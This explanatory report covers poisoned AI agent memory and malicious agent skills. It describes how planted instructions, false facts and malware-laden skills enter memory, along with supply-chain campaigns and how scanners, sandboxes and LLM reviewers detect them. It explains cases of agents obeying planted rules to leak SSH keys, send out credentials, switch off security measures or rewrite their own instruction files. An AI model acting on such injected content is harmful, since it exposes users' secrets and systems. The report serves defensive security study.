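# Harmful content in AI agent memory: malicious code, planted instructions, false facts, harmful rhetoric and encoded payloads, and how each is detected

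## How outside content enters an agent's memory and what kinds of harm it can carry

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can carry out tasks that take several steps, such as reading a folder, searching the web, editing a file and sending an email. Many agents also keep a memory store, which consists of files or a database that they write to in one session and read in later ones. A coding agent might record how a project runs its tests, and a personal assistant might record that its user is vegetarian and hates early flights. Each stored item is called a memory entry. Because entries persist, users don't have to repeat information in each session, but a sentence stored in March can also still affect what the agent does in October.

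An agent's memory can contain material that its user did not write. Agents keep notes on the web pages, emails and documents they handle, and users bring in material that somebody else wrote, such as a configuration file from a public repository or a skill (a downloadable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task). An import is any step by which such content enters memory. The payload is the part of the content that does the harm, if there is one.

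### What an agent remembers, and when it reads it

A language model by itself keeps nothing between sessions. It works from its context window, the text it can process at one time, which includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the documents it has opened and the output of its tools. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a larger window improves recall within a session, but its contents do not carry over into the next one unless something saves them.

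*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides lasting memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as preferences, policies or the address of a server. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and their outcomes, so that the agent can repeat what worked. Procedural memory holds sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows when a task fits. Dash and colleagues consider corrupted procedures more dangerous than corrupted facts, because a fact only informs the model's reasoning while a procedure directs what it does next. That seems right as a rule of thumb, though a false fact about where to send a payment can easily do more harm than a bad procedure for formatting tables.

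The harm an entry can do depends on when the agent reads it as much as on what kind of entry it is. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code loads a plain-text file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, whatever the task, and Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. Other files in the test workspace, such as notes on preferred software libraries, entered the context only if the agent opened them. Similarly, Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, copies a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at each start, whereas OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, checks its memory only when the model calls a search tool. A harmful line in an automatically loaded file is therefore in the model's context during every task, even unrelated ones, while a harmful line in a searchable store enters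 the context only if a query matches it.

Memory stores also differ in how easily a person can inspect them. A user can open CLAUDE.md in any text editor and, if the project is under version control, see who changed it and when. Other memory sits in hidden directories or on the provider's servers. A few experimental systems don't store memory as text. Lin and colleagues describe one, MemT-1.0, in which each update changes a matrix of numbers, so correcting a single fact would require evidence about which update produced which recollection. Nearly everything known about detecting harmful memory concerns memory stored as readable text.

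### Store, write function, retrieval function

Dash and colleagues represent an agent's memory system as M = (S, W, R), where S is the store. The write function, W: C → S, takes the agent's context and produces an updated store. The retrieval function, R: Q → P(E), takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries E, which may be empty.

Suppose a user asks an agent to file a supplier's invoice, and the PDF contains a note that the supplier's bank details have changed. The context c holds the user's request and the PDF. W(c) yields a store with one more entry, which gives the new account number. Three weeks later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier. The request produces a query q, R(q) returns the entry, and the agent fills in the number. If somebody forged the note, any signs of the forgery in the earlier session, such as an odd sender address, are no longer in the agent's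 context.

W takes the whole context as a single input. Dash and colleagues argue that the model cannot reliably separate this input into its parts, because it processes everything in the window as one sequence of tokens, with no structural line between instructions and data, and often cannot identify which source a passage came from. In the systems they describe, R returns entries without checking their origin, and the model treats them as its own prior knowledge.

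Processing inside S between writing and retrieval can make a harmful entry worse. Lin and colleagues follow memory through six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, executing (where an entry shapes a plan or a tool call), sharing with other agents or users, and forgetting. During storage, a system indexes, merges, compresses and discards entries. If it distils a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson may have a higher retrieval priority and seem more authoritative than the original. Entries can gain authority this way even without an attacker. Lin and colleagues cite a test by Mao and colleagues in which a user supplied a claim in one session and the testers then questioned the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and when the testers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

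### Four channels through which an agent writes

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which an agent writes to memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines the stored content.

The simplest way for content to enter memory is through an explicit command. Someone writes "remember that I prefer aisle seats", and the agent stores exactly that. The command both triggers the write and authorises the content, which the model does not evaluate separately. This is harmless when the command comes from the user. But because the model processes all its input as one stream, a similar sentence in an email or on a web page can trigger the same write.

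A second channel is a standing policy in the system prompt that tells the agent to save relevant or important information. The model applies that policy to whatever it comes across, so no one has to command it to save anything. Dash and colleagues found this kind of vague wording in OpenClaw. It is a weakness because a false statement about company procedure is just as "relevant" as a true one.

Summarising is the third way outside content enters memory. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, or when a session closes, many agents compress the history into a shorter record that they keep, a process usually called compaction. The system triggers it, and what is kept depends on both the compaction prompt and how the model summarises. These prompts typically don't require the model to keep the user's words separate from those of outside documents. The model also tends to treat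 repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim that appears in several places is more likely to be kept. Hermes compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, roughly a page of text.

The fourth channel is the skills an agent writes from its own experience. After the agent works out a new workflow, recovers from an error or receives a correction from the user, it saves what it did as a skill. The skill covers the whole run, including any step the agent took because an outside document suggested it. Hermes writes skills this way, but OpenClaw does not. Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them. Dash and colleagues see a particular danger in these revisions because the agent treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed, so a harmful step becomes more deeply embedded with each successful run.

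The same content can enter memory through different channels. If a user asks the agent to turn the last hour's work into a skill, the content enters through the first channel, an explicit command. If the agent does it unprompted, the content enters through the fourth. Dash and colleagues call the first channel a direct write and the other three inferred writes, because in those the model's reasoning selects what to keep. A filter that looks for commands to remember something may catch direct writes, but it has much less to look for in inferred writes. A write check, which is a test between the decision to store something and the act of storing it, would cover all four channels, but Dash and colleagues report that agents typically have none.

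An outsider can exploit these channels with little access. The attacker in the study by Dash and colleagues cannot read or edit the store, change the system prompt or pose as the user. They can only place content where the agent will come across it. The attack succeeds if the agent writes to memory, the entry contains what the attacker wanted, and a later session retrieves it. Lin and colleagues sort earlier attacks by the access that each assumes. At one end, AgentPoison requires the ability to add records to the agent's corpus. MINJA needs only ordinary queries to the agent, and eTAMP needs only a web page that the agent visits while working.

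### Imports that the user makes

The four channels describe what the agent does. Users can also add content to memory, sometimes bypassing the write function. When a user saves a downloaded CLAUDE.md file in a project folder, its entire contents enter S without the agent judging any of it. Gadgil and colleagues note that people now commonly share curated CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files, rule snippets and skills in public repositories. A user who pastes in one of these files adopts every instruction in it, including any they haven't read. Skills are a further complication because they often include scripts and come from registries where anyone can publish.

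A newer route is the memory export, as several providers have made it easy over roughly the past year to move what one assistant has stored about a person to another. Mistral AI's *Le Chat. Custom MCP connectors. Memories* (2025) announced the import of memories from ChatGPT on 2 September 2025, as part of a memory feature then in beta. On 2 March 2026, Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users and made it easier to copy and paste in histories from other chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). Google followed on 26 March. Sanglaji's *Make the switch* (2026) explained that Gemini users could paste in a summary of their preferences or upload their whole chat history from another provider as a ZIP file. The launch excluded business accounts, under-18s and users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.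 Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* later extended both kinds of import to British users, and Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still advertising them on 19 November 2026.

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that the user gives to their old assistant to export every stored memory. The first items listed for export are instructions about how to respond, such as "always do X" and "never do Y", in the user's own words where possible. Each line of the export should contain the content and a date, if there is one, but the format has no field for where the memory came from. The user pastes the result into Claude, which extracts what it takes to be the key information and stores it as separate entries, which the user can then review.

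If the old assistant had saved a standing rule from a web page, the rule would appear in the export among the user's own instructions, in the same format and without any record the old provider kept of its origin. This is an inference from how the feature works, not a reported incident. Dash and colleagues did not test this route, and Gadgil and colleagues excluded the question of how bad content reaches a memory file from their study. Anthropic cautions that the feature is experimental and that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. A user who reviews the entries may catch an odd one, but hardly anyone will read through a ZIP file with years of conversations, which contains everything the user ever pasted into a chat.

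The effect of such an entry depends on which systems use the memory. On 25 August 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* announced that Claude's memory now works across ordinary chat and Cowork, the company's agent product. A preference that once affected the tone of an answer can therefore also reach a system that acts on the user's behalf.

### One session or many

Prompt injection is text in outside content that a model obeys as if its user or developer had written it. Typically, the agent opens a web page that contains an instruction and carries it out during the same task. The attack works again only if the text is in the context again. Memory poisoning means getting harmful content stored in the agent's memory, where one successful write is enough to affect later sessions.

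Gadgil and colleagues compare ordinary prompt injection to reflected cross-site scripting, and poisoned memory to stored cross-site scripting. Cross-site scripting is an attack that runs the attacker's script in another person's browser. In the reflected form, the victim clicks a prepared link that contains the script, and the website returns the script in its response to that one request. In the stored form, the attacker leaves the script somewhere that the site keeps, such as a comment under an article, and everyone who opens the article receives it.

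A harmful memory entry can persist like a script stored on a website, but the two differ in other ways. A browser runs a stored script whenever the page loads, while a memory entry may not be retrieved, may lose its meaning when summarised, or may not be followed by the model. This is why Dash and colleagues count successful writes and later effects separately. A website can also neutralise a stored script by marking it as text, which the browser then displays instead of running. There is no equally reliable way to mark content as data for a language model.

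Content stored in memory can also cause harm long after it arrives. Lin and colleagues describe how an agent summarises a manipulated web page into a memory entry, then retrieves that entry days or weeks later during a different task and chooses a different tool because of it. A detector that examines one turn at a time cannot connect the two events. Studies disagree on how often outsiders can get malicious content into memory. Dash and colleagues succeeded in about half of their attempts on OpenClaw and Hermes, whereas Gadgil and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex rarely overwrote their own trusted files because of outside content, though payloads already in those files could take effect.

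OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its sixth entry, ASI06, is Memory and Context Poisoning. The *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes this as poisoning document stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's logic or trigger hidden behaviour across sessions or agents. The category is broader than memory poisoning in the strict sense because it includes context windows, which can be discarded within an hour. A co-lead of the entry writes in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that the core problem is that an agent carries untrusted input forward. The same article cites MemoryTrap, a flaw Cisco found in Claude Code that could allow a routine developer workflow to result in a persistent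 injection.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco security researcher Idan Habler uses the term "trust laundering" for cases where untrusted data mixes with trusted data and the agent then uses the mixture as a single input. He also warns companies not to assume that an entry is accurate because it has stayed in memory. An old entry may be a stale rule or a successful manipulation that nobody has removed.

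### What has to happen before harm follows

ASI06 groups together false knowledge, biased reasoning and hidden behaviour. Separating them helps with detection, and the most practical way to do so is by what must happen for the payload to do damage. Either a computer must run it, a model must follow it as an instruction, or a model or a reader must accept it as true.

Malicious code does harm when a computer runs it. A script inside a skill deletes files or sends them elsewhere once an interpreter executes it, regardless of how the model would classify the script. Code stored as text in a memory file has no such effect until it is executed by an installer, an automatic hook, or the agent using its command line.

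An instruction causes harm only when a model obeys it. Dash and colleagues give the example of a stored "preference" for skipping two-factor verification. A conventional program couldn't execute that sentence, but an agent that handles logins might act on it.

A claim does harm by being believed, which for a model means relying on it in later work. Dash and colleagues describe a document that presents re-entering one's credentials at a certain outside address as standard procedure for staying on the company's wireless network. The text contains no code and no instructions to the agent. The agent stores it as network policy and passes it on to the next person who has trouble with the connection, so the final victim is a person. This class also includes invented precedents, such as a made-up record of a past task that supposedly succeeded by fetching its settings from a particular site. It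 also includes harmful rhetoric, which is text that influences attitudes, for example by expressing contempt for a group or praising a cause. Such text may contain nothing that a fact-checker could mark as false.

Real payloads often involve more than one of these. Gadgil and colleagues planted a rule telling the agent to add a snippet to every new Python file. The snippet reads the user's private SSH key, a login credential, and prints it. For this to work, the model must obey the rule and write the snippet, and then a computer must run the file. It makes sense to classify a payload by what the stored text needs first, so this rule is an instruction. The resulting Python file is a second object that deserves its own check as code. Likewise, the invented precedent is a claim, even if the settings file it leads to contains a program.

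Dash and colleagues use a different division, based on signal strength. A strong-signal payload carries visible markers, such as a command to remember something, while a weak-signal payload reads like an ordinary fact or record. Instructions tend to be strong-signal and claims weak-signal, but there are exceptions. For example, Dash and colleagues count the repetition of a message across a document as a strong signal, even when the memory that gets stored is a plain claim, such as that returning users need no second login step. Signal strength describes how easy a payload is to notice as it enters memory, but a defender can use its effect to decide what to test for.

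Encoding changes what a scanner or human reviewer sees, but it does not add a separate class of harm. An attacker or an ordinary program can write text in Base64, which turns any data into a string of letters and digits, or in characters that do not show on a screen. Once something decodes the text, the result is code that a computer may run, an instruction that a model may obey or a claim that somebody may believe. If nothing ever decodes it, it does no harm of these kinds. Plenty of encoded material is innocent, including images and digital signatures.

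### Why wording cannot settle whether an instruction is hostile

An agent's memory might contain the entry "always use supplier X". If the user dictated it, it is an ordinary preference and the agent should follow it. If it came from supplier X's website, it is an advertisement stored as if it were the user's preference, and the agent will spend the user's money because of it. A detector that receives only the text must classify both entries the same way, so it will be wrong in one case. More training data would not help, because the detector's input does not include the entry's source.

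The second entry is harmful because a website has no authority to give this user's agent orders. Such authority depends on the subject as well as the source. An employer's purchasing department may well be entitled to tell an employee's agent which suppliers to use, but not what to do with the employee's family photographs. Lin and colleagues formalise this idea as a requirement they call write authorisation. For every entry m in the store, the source src(m) must be known, and a check auth(src(m), m, t) must confirm that this source was allowed to make this write at time t. Meeting the requirement takes both provenance, a record of where an entry came from and who authorised it, and a policy that defines which writes each source may make. A poor policy will let bad entries through even if their provenance is fully recorded.

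An instruction's wording is still evidence of whether it was planted. Hardly any user wants every program they write to print their private key, so a rule requiring this is suspicious whoever seems to have written it. Most planted instructions need not be so crude. The copied configuration file is a harder case for the authority test because the user did put it there. If the provenance record lists only "user" as the source, an instruction on line 140 would pass the test even though the user never read the whole file. The record has to include the original author as well as the person who pasted the text, and even then somebody must decide whether pasting a file means endorsing every line.

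Authority also has a limited reach. Lin and colleagues are explicit that permission to store a value does not establish its factual basis, or permission to act on it. An honest user can supply a wrong account number, and a script can wipe a disk regardless of who wrote it. Each class of payload therefore calls for its own test:

| Class | Who or what acts on it | What the raw text shows | Which test can decide |
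|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | A computer, when an installer, a hook or the agent's command line runs it | Source code or commands, or only the name of a package to install | Analysis of what the code does, by reading it and by running it in isolation |
| Planted instruction | A model that obeys it | Often an order or a standing rule; sometimes a statement about what the user prefers | A check of who wrote it and whether that source may give this order |
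| False fact or invented precedent | A model that relies on it, or a person who reads the model's answer | An ordinary statement or record, frequently with nothing odd about it | Comparison with an independent source, or with what actually happened |
| Harmful rhetoric | A reader whom it persuades, or a model that repeats it | Argument, slogans, praise or contempt, possibly without a single false sentence | Judgement against a written standard, taking into account whether the entry endorses the text or only quotes it |
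| Encoded content (a wrapper around any of the above) | Nobody, until something decodes it | Unreadable strings, or nothing visible | Decoding, followed by the test for whatever comes out |

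## Malicious code in skills, packages and memory files

Malicious code must run to do harm, and imported content can trigger it in more ways than most users would guess. Sometimes the agent chooses to run a command. In other cases, the code runs as soon as an editor or another program loads a file.

### How the code comes to run

OpenClaw skills are the best-documented case. Each skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which contains its description and instructions. Most users get their skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. When a task needs a skill, the agent reads SKILL.md and follows its instructions. While doing so, it can run shell commands, change files and open network connections.

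Often a malicious skill's folder contains no malicious code. VirusTotal, a Google service that runs submitted files through many antivirus engines, describes an example in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). The package for a skill called "Yahoo Finance" contained almost no code, but its set-up instructions asked Windows users to download and run a program, and pointed macOS users to a script that fetched one. No engine flagged the skill itself, but sixteen detected the macOS program as malicious. It was a variant of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

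People used to installation guides may paste such a command into a terminal themselves, or the agent may run it for them. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, point out that a coding agent can treat an instruction as a prerequisite for its task and carry it out even though the developer has never looked at it. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, studied skill marketplaces for the security company Snyk and identified three main attack techniques. Two use installation instructions, which either link to malware or contain disguised commands that send out the user's data. The third gets the agent to switch off security measures, which doesn't immediately benefit the skill's author.

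Skills and agents also depend on packages, reusable software that developers download from registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports an attack on MemOS, a memory system for language models and agents. An attacker published three versions of its OpenClaw plugin and one of its Python package containing a program that steals developers' credentials. In the Python package, the program ran as soon as other software imported the package. In the plugin, it ran when OpenClaw's gateway started and again each time the agent recalled a memory in response to a prompt. Inspecting the stored memories would not have revealed the attack, because the malicious code was in the software that read them.

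Attackers can also distribute tampered copies of the agent's own software. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that a malicious build of the Claude Code extension was available to users of the code editor Cursor for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. Anthropic had not made the build, but most of the file looked like the standard extension. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, without any action by the user, and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. Such extensions were already a common target by June, when VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announced an additional AI-based verdict on them from the security company Knostic.

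An outdated package can be a security risk even if nobody has tampered with it. An agent that has stored a procedure for installing a particular version will keep installing that version after the developers have fixed a security hole in a later one. Fetching whatever an outside address currently offers is also risky, because the owner of the address can change the content after a review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on content fetched this way, as did 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious.

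A script inside the skill can start just as early as a package. VirusTotal analyzed a skill for looking up prediction market odds. Its main file had more than 460 lines of valid, well-structured Python. The harmful part ran whenever the agent loaded the script, even just to display its help message, and gave the attacker a live command line on the machine. Project files can also run code on developers' computers, because editors read certain configuration files when someone opens a folder, and some of these files can start commands. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe one, distributed in a coding challenge, that led the developer's computer to run code from the web.

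Stored data can contain code too. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, store a program's objects, and loading the file to rebuild them can call functions that the file specifies. Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources. A memory store in plain text or JSON doesn't carry this risk, but an imported search index or machine learning model might. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) mentions that researchers at the security company Acronis found malicious payloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, disguised as models, datasets and AI applications.

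### Code that rewrites the agent's memory

The code described so far attacks the computer by stealing credentials or giving an attacker access. Code can also attack the agent by changing its memory, in which case the computer may show no sign of infection.

One example is a skill called "devinism", which presents itself as the first AI religion and a harmless experiment in how ideas spread between agents. Its installer copies the skill into the local folder and adds reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, two files that OpenClaw loads each time it runs. VirusTotal points out that deleting the skill may leave those lines in place, so they still reach the model. The same method could store a rule to always run commands without asking. Once the installer has finished, the remaining payload is a planted instruction in a text file, which doesn't need a suspicious process to keep running or any contact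 with an outside server.

A stolen credential or a new remote login leaves traces in network logs and system files, whereas a rewritten memory may differ from the original by one line. Tests of a skill should therefore compare the memory files before and after installation, as well as monitor what the script does to the rest of the machine. VirusTotal recommends making persistent instruction files unchangeable by default and reviewing edits to them as carefully as changes to code.

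A routine developer workflow could trigger MemoryTrap, a flaw in Claude Code. Cisco's Idan Habler told Help Net Security that the flaw let an attacker influence Claude Code's persistent memory and other instructions the agent trusts. Later sessions then read the altered material as legitimate context. Because agents share context, a poisoned entry could also spread to another user's conversation or to a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task.

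Habler says the method has been disclosed and fixed, but he does not say which change to Claude Code fixed it. His general advice is that developers should isolate the system prompt from data that users or outsiders control, because an agent may otherwise mistake a hidden harmful input for a system instruction. He also recommends scanning memory when one agent passes it to another.

### How common malicious skills are

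The first coordinated campaign that researchers documented began in late January 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* counted 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January, then another 386 by 2 February. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and all used the same control server, so a single operator may well have been behind them.

Later counts vary widely. VirusTotal and Snyk published theirs within days of each other. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, examined the marketplace itself and also cites an early estimate by the antivirus company Bitdefender. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) gives figures from ESET, another antivirus company, for the start and end of a three-month period. The table's percentages for ESET and for Snyk's confirmed cases are calculated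 from the published counts.

| Who counted | When (2026) | Skills examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Early February | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first weeks | Malicious payloads | About 17% |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | More than 3,016 | Malicious characteristics, according to a language model | "Hundreds", with 314 linked to one account |
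| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | 3–5 February | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | 3–5 February | 3,984 | At least one critical security issue | 534 (13.4%) |
| ESET, in Help Net Security | March | 60,000 | Malicious | About 600 (1%) |
| ESET, in Help Net Security | May | Almost 900,000 | Malicious | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |
| Unit 42 | Early in the year | 49,943 | Behaviour that differs from the skill's description | 39,933 (80.0%) |
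| Acronis, in Help Net Security | November | Not stated | Malicious | More than 575 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. Unit 42's 80% does not measure malice, because a skill can do something its description leaves out for innocent reasons, such as carelessness. Snyk's 534 skills had a critical finding, such as a download from an unfamiliar source, but not all of them were malicious. Its figure of 76 is a minimum, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review every skill their detectors flagged. The 314 skills that VirusTotal attributed to a single account are about a tenth of its sample, and OpenSourceMalware's 386 would be about a tenth of Snyk's. The true share of malicious skills on ClawHub in early February was therefore probably much closer to 10% than to 2%.

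The number of malicious skills reported also depends on whether copies count. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted it again if somebody republished it under a new name or account. They found that one party had generated more than 40 skills on the same pattern. A few attackers can therefore account for much of the total, so the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to how many people are making them.

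The set of skills changes too. ESET's count of malicious skills grew fivefold between March and May, but the number of skills it scanned grew fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell to about a third of what it had been. The ecosystem may have become safer, or ESET may have begun scanning larger and cleaner collections. The Acronis figure can't be used to answer such questions because it came without a total.

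In October 2026, VirusTotal published Part III of its *From Automation to Infection* series. Part III covered 35,878 submitted skills, about twelve times as many as in February, according to a separate VirusTotal post, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). Submissions are not a random sample. Some people submit files because the files look suspicious, and after February ClawHub began sending VirusTotal every skill its users upload. A change in the share of malicious submissions would therefore be hard to interpret.

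These counts don't measure how many people an attack reached. In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported a credential-theft campaign on skills.sh, a skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* explains that the attackers cloned existing skills under similar names and added malicious instructions after the copies had gathered downloads. The instructions directed agents to collect SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, and other secrets, and send them to the attackers.

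One family of these skills was installed more than 1.7 million times, but Zenity could not say how many victims there were. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* notes that the skills were trending in the registry on 11 July and still trending on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft have since removed them, but copies remain on users' machines until someone deletes them.

The campaign also changes how to interpret a result from February, when Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. They considered this consistent with popularity filtering out bad skills, but warned that attackers can inflate download numbers. Five months later, a malicious family was among the registry's most visible items.

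### File hashes and signatures

Looking up a file's hash takes less computation than any other test for malicious code. A hash function such as SHA-256 uses the file's bytes to compute a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint. The scanner looks up this string in a database and reports whether the file is known to be malicious, known to be harmless or unknown. PCQuest's *AI agent skills are quietly becoming a major security risk* describes how ClawHub uses hash lookups. ClawHub packages each uploaded skill, computes the package's hash and checks it against VirusTotal's records. If there is no verdict, VirusTotal scans the whole package. ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks the download, and it repeats the scan later.

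A hash match is strong evidence that a file is malicious, because two different files practically never have the same SHA-256 hash. A missing match is very weak evidence of safety, since changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and a file that nobody has submitted before won't match either. For example, nobody had ever submitted the relevant malicious files from the TrojanPony campaign to VirusTotal. Since July 2026, the campaign has offered working copies of popular skills with a password stealer added. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* reports that the security company AIR Security had found 487 affected code repositories by 26 November, 413 of them surviving copies of the malicious skills.

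Hashes are even less useful for memory files. One of VirusTotal's engineers built an experimental plugin that scans an OpenClaw agent's files. To avoid uploading private prompts, by default it only looks up the hashes of instruction files such as SKILL.md and AGENTS.md, rather than sending their contents. But a personal memory file is usually unique to its owner, so the lookup will nearly always return "unknown" whether or not someone has added a harmful line.

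A signature describes a pattern that a scanner looks for in files, such as a sequence of bytes or a combination of text strings. Unlike a hash, one signature can match many variants of the same program. Somebody first has to find and analyse an example, though, and new malware may share no recognisable pattern with older samples. The security company Arctic Wolf found that signature-based antivirus products had missed 39% of the 22,331 files in its research at the time of collection. Those files were ordinary malware, not agent skills, so the percentage doesn't directly apply to skills.

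### Why antivirus tools say little about a text file

Antivirus engines look for traits of harmful programs, such as a known piece of machine code or suspicious behaviour when the program runs. An instruction in SKILL.md to download and run a tool has none of these traits, because it is plain English in a harmless file format. Ordinary installation guides contain almost identical sentences, so a signature that matched all of them would flag a large share of legitimate software documentation.

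An engine may still detect the program that the sentence leads to. In the Yahoo Finance case, several engines detected the downloads, although none detected the skill. Antivirus software on the user's computer can therefore still catch the program if it recognises the program and checks it before it runs.

An attack can also work without a second program, because an agent can already read files and send data. The text only has to direct those abilities at the wrong target. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a skill with instructions to send API keys (passwords that programs use to access online services) and configuration files to outside addresses, under the pretext of maintenance. It had gone undetected for almost two months. They also found two settings files that route Claude Code's traffic through another company's server instead of Anthropic's. Both are valid configuration files, but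 whoever runs the server could read the user's prompts and source code.

Most attackers combine prompt injection with malicious code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious code patterns in all 76 of their confirmed cases, and 91% also contained prompt injection. They argue that the injected text makes the agent accept code that a person would normally reject. A scanner that checks only text or only code will miss part of such an attack.

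### Reading the code and running it

Static analysis examines source code or a compiled program without running it and lists what the code can do, such as read a password file or open a connection. More advanced tools trace how data moves through the program. They can establish that the contents of a particular file end up in a message to an outside server, which is much more informative than knowing only that the program can read files and send messages.

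A capability isn't proof of bad intent, since a legitimate backup tool also has to read the user's files and send them elsewhere. Unit 42 therefore compares what a skill does with what its description declares, and looks for suspicious combinations, such as reading a file, encoding it and sending it over the network. The comparison found 250,706 discrepancies on ClawHub, far too many to investigate by hand. Static analysis also misses code that isn't in the package yet. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* warns that a skill can look harmless at first, with the malicious part appearing two or more stages later.

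A sandbox is an isolated computer on which an analyst can run suspicious code safely. The analyst gives it the skill and a task, and it records the files the skill changes, the processes it starts and the servers it contacts. This can reveal later stages of an attack that the original package doesn't contain. When Zenity's researchers ran the skills from the skills.sh campaign this way, they saw credentials being collected and servers still delivering payloads.

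A sandbox records only what the code does during that run. Malware may wait for a certain date or operating system, and the attacker's server may send a harmless file on the day of the test. The sandbox also has to contain something worth stealing. VirusTotal describes a weather skill that fetches the forecast but also sends away the file in which users typically keep their API keys. In a sandbox without such a file, the skill might appear to do nothing except report the weather, so analysts need to plant fake credentials and inspect the contents of outgoing messages.

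Written instructions are even harder to test, because the sandbox must include an agent. Whether the test shows any malicious behavior depends on the model, the task and the agent's permissions, and the same agent may follow an instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. A test that finds nothing with one model is therefore only weak evidence that the instructions are safe with another.

### Cohen's proof

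Some of these failures are engineering problems, but detection also has a limit that engineering cannot remove. In 1984 the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program is a virus, which he defined as a program that copies itself into other programs.

Suppose D is a perfect virus detector. We can write a program P that first runs D on itself. If D classifies P as a virus, P stops without copying itself. Otherwise, P copies itself into other programs. D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. The same argument applies to other behaviour, such as sending a password to a stranger.

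This result rules out a detector that is right about every program, but it allows one that catches every virus and also flags some harmless programs. Flagging every program would meet that standard, but it would be impractical. The proof also doesn't show how often a good detector fails on the malware that people actually write. Because any detector will get some cases wrong or fail to decide them, a system needs a rule for handling those cases. A cautious system can refuse to run unknown code, or run it without network access or credentials so that a mistake does less damage.

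### Asking a language model what the code does

Skills mix code with ordinary language, so several companies now use a language model to read both. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash in February, analyzes the whole skill package, starting with SKILL.md and including any scripts it refers to. It briefly describes the skill's security-relevant behavior, such as downloading outside code or reading sensitive data, regardless of the skill's stated purpose. Code Insight identified the download instructions in the Yahoo Finance skill and the theft of API keys that other scanners had missed.

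Snyk's scanner combines language models with fixed rules and applies a set of security policies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues refer to eight policies, although their table lists nine. Three cover critical problems: prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads. Passwords written directly into a skill and unsafe handling of credentials count as high risk. The medium-risk policies cover outside content, unverifiable dependencies, access to money and changes to system services. A high- or medium-risk finding indicates exposure to attack, but the skill may be well intentioned.

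Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that the critical detectors flagged 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and none of the 100 popular skills from skills.sh, but they caution that these results apply only to their curated set. The malicious skills in that set came from those the same scanner had already flagged, so the test could not include any that escaped every detector. The 90–100% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many malicious skills the scanner misses.

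The absence of false positives in 100 cases is also weak evidence. It is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, even if the 100 skills were typical, which popular skills probably aren't. If ESET's labels are correct, a detector with a 3% false-positive rate that catches 95% of malicious skills would find about 2,850 of them in ESET's collection from May and wrongly flag about 27,000 other skills, so fewer than one in ten alerts would be right. Better evidence would require a large random sample labelled by people who hadn't seen the scanner's results.

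Language models can also invent behaviour that isn't in the code. Unit 42 reduces this risk by rejecting any claim about a skill's abilities that the model can't support with a quotation from the source. Its reports also give the file and line so that a person can check. These measures can't reveal behaviour that the model overlooked or code that a server delivers later.

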